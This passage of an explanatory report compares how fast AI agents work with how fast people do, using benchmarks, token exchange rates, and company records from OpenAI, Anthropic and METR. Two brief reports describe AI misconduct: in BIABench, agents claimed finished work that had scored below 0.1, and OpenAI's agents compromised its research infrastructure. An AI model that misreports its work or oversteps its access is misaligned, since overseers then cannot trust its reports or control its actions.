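| Office tasks, person handing everything to AI tools | Wang and colleagues | Person's total time, with checking | About 0.85 |
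| Professional tasks, person reviewing an AI draft | Calculated from Patwardhan and colleagues | Running time, review and rework | About 1.5 |
| Data analysis, person finding the files for an agent | Wang and colleagues | Whole job | 3.2 |
| Software, machine learning and security tasks | METR | Running time, successes only | "Several times" |
| Office tasks that both sides completed | Wang and colleagues | Running time | 8.5 |
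| Professional tasks, AI draft only | OpenAI, for GDPval | Running time against estimated human time | About 100 |

Much of the order is explained by how often an AI has to stop and look. A person can click, see the result and click again within a second or two. An agent has to send a screenshot to a model, wait for the model to read it and reply, and then wait for the computer. If each round takes 15 seconds, a task of ten quick clicks takes the agent two and a half minutes. But if the agent can write a 20-page report in a single round, the delay hardly matters, because a person would need hours. An agent can therefore be slower than a person at changing a setting in a program but much faster at writing code.

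The ratios for GDPval and for desktop work also differ because of the time people spend checking the AI's output. The result of the snake game is clear without review, but someone has to review a seven-hour piece of professional work, and that soon takes longer than the model's work did.

### Which attempts count

Most of these comparisons leave out some attempts, which can make either side look faster. METR's statement and the ratio of 8.5 cover only tasks that the AI completed. Those are likely to be the tasks that suit it best, so these results don't show how fast it would be at the others if it could do them.

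Failed attempts also take time. Suppose a person needs 85 minutes for a task, and an agent needs 10 minutes when it succeeds, a ratio of 8.5. If half the agent's attempts fail, and each failure takes 21 minutes, the agent produces one good result every 31 minutes on average. The ratio falls to 2.7, before counting the time spent checking which attempts succeeded. In *BIABench*, the agents' own reports were a poor guide to which attempts had succeeded. Claude Code and Codex had seven runs between them that delivered files but scored below 0.1, and at the end of all seven the agent claimed the work was complete.

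The calculation also assumes that another attempt might work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On the tasks it always failed, more attempts would not have helped, however quick they were.

METR usually averages only the successful human attempts, so people's failures are left out too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts lengthens the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. Counting them would probably also raise speed ratios, because the average human time per success would be longer. A comparison that leaves out both human and AI failures therefore has two opposing errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

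Speed ratios also depend heavily on who the people are. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires. A colleague who already knew the code would be faster, which would lower the AI's speed ratio. The online participants in *Realtime-Bench* were new to its auctions and booking forms, and a few practice rounds might have raised their 7.3% considerably. *OSExpert* used experts, which partly explains why its agents look so slow. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Speed ratios are likely to be about as sensitive.

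Timed comparisons can also mislead when the person and the AI do different amounts of work. A freelancer who makes a website fit three kinds of screen takes longer than an agent that makes it fit only laptops. If the client wanted only the laptop version, the freelancer's extra work makes the agent look faster than it is. If the client needed all three, there is no speed ratio to calculate, because the agent didn't finish the job.

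Finally, the measured time includes delays from the test computer, which typically takes two or three seconds to carry out an agent's action and return a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that returned the screenshot in less than 30 milliseconds. This cut the time the computer spent on each task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but GPT-6 Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. The screenshots now arrived before the programs had reacted. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and took another 5.8 seconds to request a new one.

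## How many tokens equal a minute of human thought

Steinhardt's conversion treats a minute of human thought as about 500 tokens, but that is only a rate of silent talking. To estimate how fast a model works, a forecaster needs an exchange rate: the number of tokens a model has to write to do what takes a person a minute. As long as writing takes up nearly all of the model's time, the rest is arithmetic:

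speed ratio = 60 × tokens per second ÷ tokens per minute of human work

At 100 tokens per second, an exchange rate of 500 gives the familiar ratio of 12, and an exchange rate of 5,000 gives 1.2.

### Problems that are hard for both

The most direct evidence comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), a study by neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, then compared how long people took, measured to the millisecond, with the number of tokens in the models' chains of thought. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort spent on a problem.

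The study, published in PNAS in November 2025, covered six types of problem that used words or numbers, plus the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open models gave similar results. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues reran R1 on the six types other than ARC. The table compares R1's accuracy with that of the people in the original study.

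| Problem type | Problems | People | People's accuracy | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 for both arithmetic types | 96.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 60 for both arithmetic types | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100% |
| Relations, such as who is taller than whom | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
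| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

Hu and Wang (2026) found in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that problems that took people longer also tended to take R1 more tokens. Among problems of the same type, the correlation between people's times and R1's token counts averaged 0.57, so token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in how long people took.

Across problem types, the correlation between human time and model tokens was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. The correlation is based on only seven averages, which range from simple sums to difficult visual puzzles. It is good evidence that the kinds of problem that take people longer also take R1 more tokens, but weaker evidence about any particular problem.

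A follow-up used problems whose difficulty is hard to judge from their wording. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people to choose the better explanation for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Across 160 items, after controlling for item length, the correlations between people's times and the token counts of seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation for DeepSeek V3, which its developers had not trained as a reasoning model, was 0.20.

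Token counts also vary by chance. Arthur ran each item 25 times through OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with some randomness in token choice. Averaging the counts raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. An exchange rate taken from one run of one problem could be far off for that reason alone.

### Why the correlation sets no scale

Multiplying every token count by ten doesn't change the correlation between token counts and human solving times. Suppose three problems take a person 10, 20 and 40 seconds, and three models solve them, each generating 100 tokens per second.

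| | Tokens for the three problems | Speed ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100, 200, 400 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Model B | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Model C | 100, 400, 1,600 | 10, 5, 2.5 |

All three models' token counts correlate perfectly with the person's times, though for model C this requires first taking logarithms of both, as Arthur does and as Hu and Wang do. Yet model A is ten times as fast as model B, and model C gets slower relative to the person as the problems get harder. A correlation of 0.97 is compatible with any of these patterns.

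Models differ in how many tokens they use to reach a correct answer. Hu and colleagues studied six small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning it trained them to imitate R1's written reasoning. These models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as comparable models without this training. If the shorter style made a model 12 times as fast as a person, the longer one would make it only about 5 times as fast. The distilled models' token counts also matched human times less closely, at 0.34 compared with 0.64 for R1. Hu and colleagues describe the 2.44 as a fixed multiplier regardless of difficulty, but they got it by fitting a line to each model's averages, so single problems could differ from it considerably.

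A person's response time includes reading the question, which a model's token count leaves out. Arthur's items averaged 33.5 words, which would take about 8 seconds to read at Brysbaert's average speed. Participants averaged 9.2 minutes for the whole session of 40 items, or about 14 seconds per item at most, so more than half of their measured time may have been spent reading. Arthur removes the effect of length from the correlations, but dividing tokens by the raw times would count reading as thought.

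### Whether the tokens are needed

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) criticized the MIT study in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, arguing that a match between a model's token counts and people's solving times doesn't imply similar reasoning. They varied how much gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the seven types of problem, and in one condition removed its written reasoning altogether. This barely changed its accuracy on five of the six types. They also found that the model used similar numbers of tokens to add one-digit and two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. They suspect that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with long solutions.

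Hu and Wang defend part of the original finding. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems in four ways, such as with and without carrying, and ran each comparison in both digits and words. Across two models and three effort settings, that made 48 comparisons, and the models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of them. Vankov and colleagues' comparison of one-digit and two-digit sums used only 12 problems, so it may have missed a small difference. Hu and Wang also found that changing the effort setting barely changed the match with human times. This result is less informative than it looks, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic.

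In their replies to critics, which Hu and Wang summarise, the MIT researchers defend the match as a regularity in behaviour and don't claim that the mechanism is the same. People and models also seem to spend extra effort differently. When people attempt the same grid puzzle, successful attempts tend to last longer than failures, whereas models tend to write more when they fail.

Removing the written reasoning matters more for speed estimates than the argument about mechanisms does. If a model can answer just as well without its chain of thought, the length of that chain reflects how the model usually writes, not the minimum time it needs to answer.

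### Several minutes of work in a few forward passes

Without writing any reasoning, a model can solve some problems that take a person minutes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 competition mathematics problems immediately, and it got 45% right. Most of the problems were from American middle-school contests, and most of the rest were from Hungarian high-school contests.

Its accuracy rose to 51% when the prompt included useless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers, and changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. On problems that would take a good high-school contestant an estimated three to four minutes, Opus 4.5 was right about half the time when the prompt contained five repeats. (The estimates came from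 Opus 4.5 itself, and nobody timed any contestants.)

The answer to one of these problems is usually a single number, so the model writes it in one or a few forward passes. A person works through most of the steps in sequence and can hold only a few intermediate results in mind. The layers of a forward pass also run in sequence, but each layer can do many calculations in parallel. For example, a person asked which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Leonhard Euler's age at death might spend a minute looking up that Euler died at 76 and then that element 76 is osmium. A model that has learned both facts could retrieve the first in its earlier layers and the second in its later ones, before it writes anything.

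Filler probably helps because the model processes the prompt in parallel. Each extra token gives it another place to do calculations, and the pass that produces the answer can use the results. But filler doesn't add layers, so it doesn't raise the limit on how many steps the model can do in sequence within one pass. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass. The experiment is therefore more informative about problems with many small parts than about long chains of argument. It also used a lot of arithmetic, and the gain may not carry over to other kinds of work.

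These results make a fixed conversion hard to defend. At 500 tokens per minute, a problem that takes a person three and a half minutes should take a model 1,750 tokens. If Opus 4.5 answers in five tokens, the conversion rate is 1.4 tokens per minute. If reading the prompt and replying take two seconds, the speed ratio is 105. When the same model could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, it solved 90.6% of the full set. A problem that used the whole allowance would take two minutes at 100 tokens per second, a speed ratio of 1.75. The extra reasoning makes the model more reliable, so the conversion rate depends on how often the answer has to be right.

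Models can also reach a given accuracy with fewer tokens than one long chain of thought uses. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made a reasoning model skip its thinking stage and write several proofs of each theorem, and an automatic checker picked out any valid one. This solved 36.4% of MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, with about 190,000 tokens in total, while a single attempt with full thinking solved 34.8% with about 744,000. The waiting time fell by a factor of 6.5, more than the token count did, because the attempts could run in parallel. Without a checker, someone would have to find the valid proof among the failed attempts.

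### From tokens per hour of work to a speed ratio

On longer tasks, models usually need far more than 500 tokens per minute of human work. Epoch AI gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for GPT-5 to do an hour of human software work, which is about 1,700 to 17,000 tokens per minute.

If a model generates 100 tokens per second and needs 100,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, it finishes in 17 minutes and is 3.6 times as fast as the person. If it needs a million tokens, it takes 2.8 hours and is 0.36 times as fast. The model and the person take equally long at 360,000 tokens. Comparing raw token rates gives a speed ratio of 12 in every case, which is right only if the model needs 30,000 tokens for the task.

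This calculation assumes that the model writes all the tokens. An agent also reads, and it may reread the same files and earlier messages at every step. Epoch AI treats the range as output, pricing all of it at GPT-5's output rate of $10 per million tokens. But METR's published data on the runs give only a combined total of tokens read and written for each attempt. The answer depends heavily on the split between the two, as the table shows.

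| Share of the total that the model writes | Tokens written | Writing time at 100 tokens per second | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 2.8 hours | 3.6 to 0.36 |
| Half | 50,000 to 500,000 | 8 to 83 minutes | 7.2 to 0.72 |
| 1 token in 26 | 3,800 to 38,000 | 38 seconds to 6.4 minutes | 94 to 9.4 |

The bottom row uses Epoch's assumption for Meta's staff, that agents read 25 tokens for each one they write. If the model reads 20,000 tokens per second, reading would add less than a minute even at the high end of that row's range. None of the rows include the time an agent spends waiting for software.

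Costs offer a rough check. GPT-5's successful attempts at METR tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, calculated at a price halfway between its input and output rates. That halfway price must lie between $5 and $10 per million tokens, so the median attempt used about 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, input and output combined. For a 90-minute task, this is 86,000 to 172,000 tokens per hour of human work, near the bottom of Epoch's range. If half of those tokens were output, an assumption that matched the recorded cost of a few runs reasonably well, GPT-5 running at 100 tokens per second would be about 4 to 8 times as fast as a person. This fits METR's remark that agents are typically "several times" faster on tasks they complete. Counting failed attempts would lower this speed estimate.

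For short questions, separating reasoning tokens from the prompt and visible answer hardly matters. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of benchmark runs with reasoning switched on, leaving about 5% for the prompt and answer combined.

METR's totals may also exceed what the tasks require. METR (2026) notes that evaluators commonly raise the spending limit until a model's score stops improving, and contrasts this with finding the smallest amount that reaches a chosen score. The original time-horizon study used the first method, with token limits high enough for success rates to level off, but an exchange rate requires the second.

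### The same task at different effort settings

Users can now change how many tokens a model writes per minute of human thought by adjusting its effort setting. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lengthened its average answer on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. The examination allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, so the model wrote about 380 tokens per minute of exam time at the lower setting and 950 at the higher one. At 100 tokens per second, its speed ratio would be about 16 at the lower setting and 6 at the higher one.

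These rates lie on either side of Steinhardt's 500, partly by luck. They assume 12 minutes per problem, which is the time available, but most contestants solve fewer than half of the problems. If contestants averaged 30 minutes per solved problem, the rates would drop to about 150 and 380.

Across eight reasoning benchmarks, the higher setting raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

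The range is much wider for GPT-5. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested whether features such as a preselected option would sway models making a series of choices. When an option was preselected, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium. The time a human needs for the decision doesn't change with the model's effort setting, so a forecaster using the same model and task could get exchange rates that differ by a factor of 100.

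### Translation

Translation is at the opposite extreme from debugging. Epoch AI gives no measurement for it, but an invented example shows how large the gap could be. If a professional translates 2,500 words in an eight-hour day, a model that translates directly writes only the finished text, about 3,300 tokens in English. That is 7 tokens per minute of human work. At 100 tokens per second, the model finishes in 33 seconds and is about 860 times as fast as the translator, which is 72 times the usual ratio of 12.

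The translator's day probably includes looking up terms and revising the draft, which the client may still want. If an editor read the model's version at 238 words per minute and changed nothing, the job would take about 11 minutes and the ratio would drop to roughly 43. A model that reasoned about the text first would need more tokens, but even with ten times as many, it would use fewer than 70 per minute of human work.

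The next table puts the main cases on one scale. The ratios are for a model writing 100 tokens per second and leave out checking and failed attempts.

| Task | Tokens written per minute of human work | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problem, no written reasoning | 1.4 | about 105, for a two-second reply |
| Translation, invented example | 7 | 860 |
| 2026 examination problem, lower effort | 380 | 16 |
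| Steinhardt's conversion | 500 | 12 |
| 2026 examination problem, higher effort | 950 | 6 |
| Software task, if all tokens are output | 1,700 to 17,000 | 3.6 to 0.36 |

Most of the spread probably comes from how much the model has to search. When a model translates, the source text largely determines what comes next, so a capable model can write an acceptable sentence on the first attempt. An agent fixing a program has to guess, run a test, read the error and often start again, and every wrong guess adds tokens that don't end up in the finished code.

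## Speed observed in deployed systems and AI laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish records of how much work agents do for their own staff. The records cover real jobs, where people choose what to hand over, run several agents at once and step in when something goes wrong. The gains in research progress are much smaller than one would expect from token speeds. Outside evaluators estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

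### Agent-hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. OpenAI wrote the underlying paper with researchers at Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside OpenAI regularly ran Codex for more than 60 hours a day, which is possible only with agents running in parallel. Fitting 60 hours into an eight-hour day would take seven or eight agents at once.

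OpenAI also had a language model read transcripts from a random sample of individual customers and estimate how long a person would need for each request. By May 2026, 80.6% of these users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than 30 minutes, 70.2% had made one estimated at more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. Because these are shares of users rather than tasks, a user with one long request among hundreds of short ones counts in full. The figures also don't account for how long Codex took or whether it succeeded.

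OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents across its whole research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and explains that the total adds up the hours of agents running at the same time, including subagents that other agents start.

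Agent-hours measure how long software was running. If a researcher starts three agents at nine and all three stop at five, they add three agent-workdays to the total, regardless of how much they got done. Hardware that produced tokens twice as fast could nearly halve the agent-hours needed for the same work, so the total might fall as agents get faster.

Individual researchers also differ widely from the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A minority of researchers probably accounts for most of the running time.

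Agents still needed help with longer work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Long unattended runs are also rare in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ftrain quotes an Anthropic study in which only about one in a thousand turns (single stretches of work by the agent) lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic explains that Claude pauses to ask for feedback and users interrupt it.

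### Time saved in 5,305 coding sessions

In February 2026, Amy Deng published an analysis for METR (2026) that tried to estimate how much time coding agents save. Deng used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from the previous month, all by seven members of METR's technical staff. For each person and day, Deng calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

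Deng measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents. For the time without AI, Deng had one model condense the transcripts and another, GPT-5, estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would take to produce the successful results. Deng told GPT-5 to ignore failed or abandoned requests and any work that existed only because of the agents, such as setting them up.

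The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. They depend on how much of the person's time a task took, not on how long the agent ran. If someone types one instruction and an agent then works alone for three hours on a job that would take an engineer two, Deng's method counts ten minutes of human time and gives a factor of 12, although the agent was slower than the engineer. Running several agents at once can also raise the factor without any agent working faster. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

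Deng treats the factors as soft upper bounds on the gain in productivity, partly because people use agents for things they wouldn't otherwise bother to do. One staff member looked back at eight pieces of work and judged that about half were of this kind. They accounted for 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, a factor of 4 would shrink to about 2.1. METR (2026) has since run a survey that asks people separately how much AI raises their speed and how much it raises the value of their work.

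GPT-5 probably also overestimated how long the work would have taken by hand. Deng could compare its estimates with people's in only 34 cases, and GPT-5's were longer in most of them. The two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other. METR's staff also specialise in their tasks, so they would probably have needed less time than the experienced engineer assumed in GPT-5's estimates.

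The transcripts leave out the rest of the working day. In Deng's example, a researcher codes for four hours with a time savings factor of 4, then spends four hours in meetings. The researcher gets through 20 hours' worth of work in eight, or 2.5 times the usual amount. That figure assumes that the extra code is as useful as the rest of the work. If the job needs equal amounts of coding and meetings, measured by the time they took before AI, the same saving raises output by a factor of only 1.6. Four hours of AI-assisted coding a day is realistic, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it.

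Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to Codex's public code. Three models estimated how long one engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors made. On 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, a contributor produced work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI, compared with 2 of 101 days a year earlier. On three-quarters of the days, the estimate was below 12 hours. For the typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch likewise calls its result an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

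### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for research, using a standard formula from economics:

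research output = (code produced)^β × (everything else produced)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with coding, a researcher who produces eight times as much code is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Kwa's estimate of the overall gain changes little with how well extra code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would spend less of their day coding, so AI must have sped up coding about 23-fold for them to produce eight times as much code. They would put the time saved into other work, and the overall gain would be 2.75. If code substitutes well, researchers would spend most of their day on it, so AI would need to speed up coding only about fivefold, and the gain would be 2.9.

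Longer code is a more serious problem. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, the middle of that range, its engineers' real output is only 4.4 times what it was, and the gain in research output falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is roughly 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

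In March 2026, the median respondent to an internal Anthropic survey thought AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood Research thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

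People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

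### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can measure how quickly a company's models improve instead of asking staff how productive they feel. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed unpublished internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

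According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index, which was the main measure, combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

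Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall estimate was a doubling, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The measure covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

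METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9 times the baseline, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

### Why fast tokens have only doubled the pace

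The table compares these gains with the token speed of leading models in their standard modes.

| What the multiple describes | Source | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Token speed against human inner speech | Steinhardt's human rate, 2026 models | 6 to 9 |
| Code per engineer per day at Anthropic | Anthropic | 8 |
| Time saved on tasks done with Claude Code | METR, Deng's analysis | 1.5 to 13 |
| Agent running time per human workday | OpenAI | 3.1 |
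| Output per researcher at Anthropic, from coding agents | Kwa | about 2.5 |
| Pace of benchmark progress at Anthropic | METR | 1.9 |

The last figure compares a company of people and AI systems with the same company at an earlier date, when it already used some AI, so it is not a speed ratio between an AI and a person. But a forecaster who counted tokens as research output would expect a far larger change. If OpenAI's agents wrote at 6 to 9 times the rate of inner speech for all 3.1 workdays, they would produce roughly 20 to 30 days' worth of inner speech for each day of human work. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its usage figures.

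Part of the difference comes from experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress depends on researchers' output to the power of 0.55 and on computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, making researchers ten times as productive would raise the pace only about 3.5 times. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold rise in the pace would require researchers to be about 2.7 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. The agreement lends the estimate some support, but Greenblatt's exponents are uncertain and METR's 80% is a guess.

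Each of OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began tracking the number in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Safety measures can also slow research. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions. Teams used much less computing power for reinforcement learning while they adapted, and generating tokens faster would not have removed that delay.

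Agents also wait for people, for instance when the user who has to correct them is in a meeting. But they can remove other waits, since a researcher who would once have waited for a colleague can now ask an agent. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

AI still does little of the work that requires the most judgement. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the tokens agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. An agent that prepares ten experiments in an hour saves little time if a researcher then needs a day to decide which are worth running.

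The speedup could grow beyond a doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's researchers also told METR of early signs that AI might soon contribute to the most important work without supervision.

### Missing comparisons and redacted evidence

METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to use as a comparison, so it compared the company with its own past. Other things besides AI use changed over the same period. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked this to reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise benchmark scores faster even if AI hasn't sped up the research behind it. Reasoning models arrived well before October 2025, so they are unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's later rise, but a more recent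 change in method could have had a similar effect.

Randomised trials can provide a proper comparison for individual tasks, but they have become difficult to run. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for. When METR tried again with newer models, some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw results showed (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Many developers were also running several agents at once, which made individual tasks hard to time. METR (2026) has suggested shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules.

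None of the company records isolates the effect of token speed, because new models usually also bring better answers, new tools and changes in how people work. A fairer test would compare how much useful research similar teams complete when some use a model in standard mode and others use the same model in fast mode.

The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge why the pace had only doubled. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety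 and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the work but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Published and private versions of the same estimate can give different impressions. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models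 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Better records would help even without a comparison group. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time, how computing power is used, and how much the company spends on computing rather than staff. Companies could share sensitive figures with auditors or governments in confidence. An auditor could then check whether the hours agents save go into new research, correcting the agents' work or waiting for chips.
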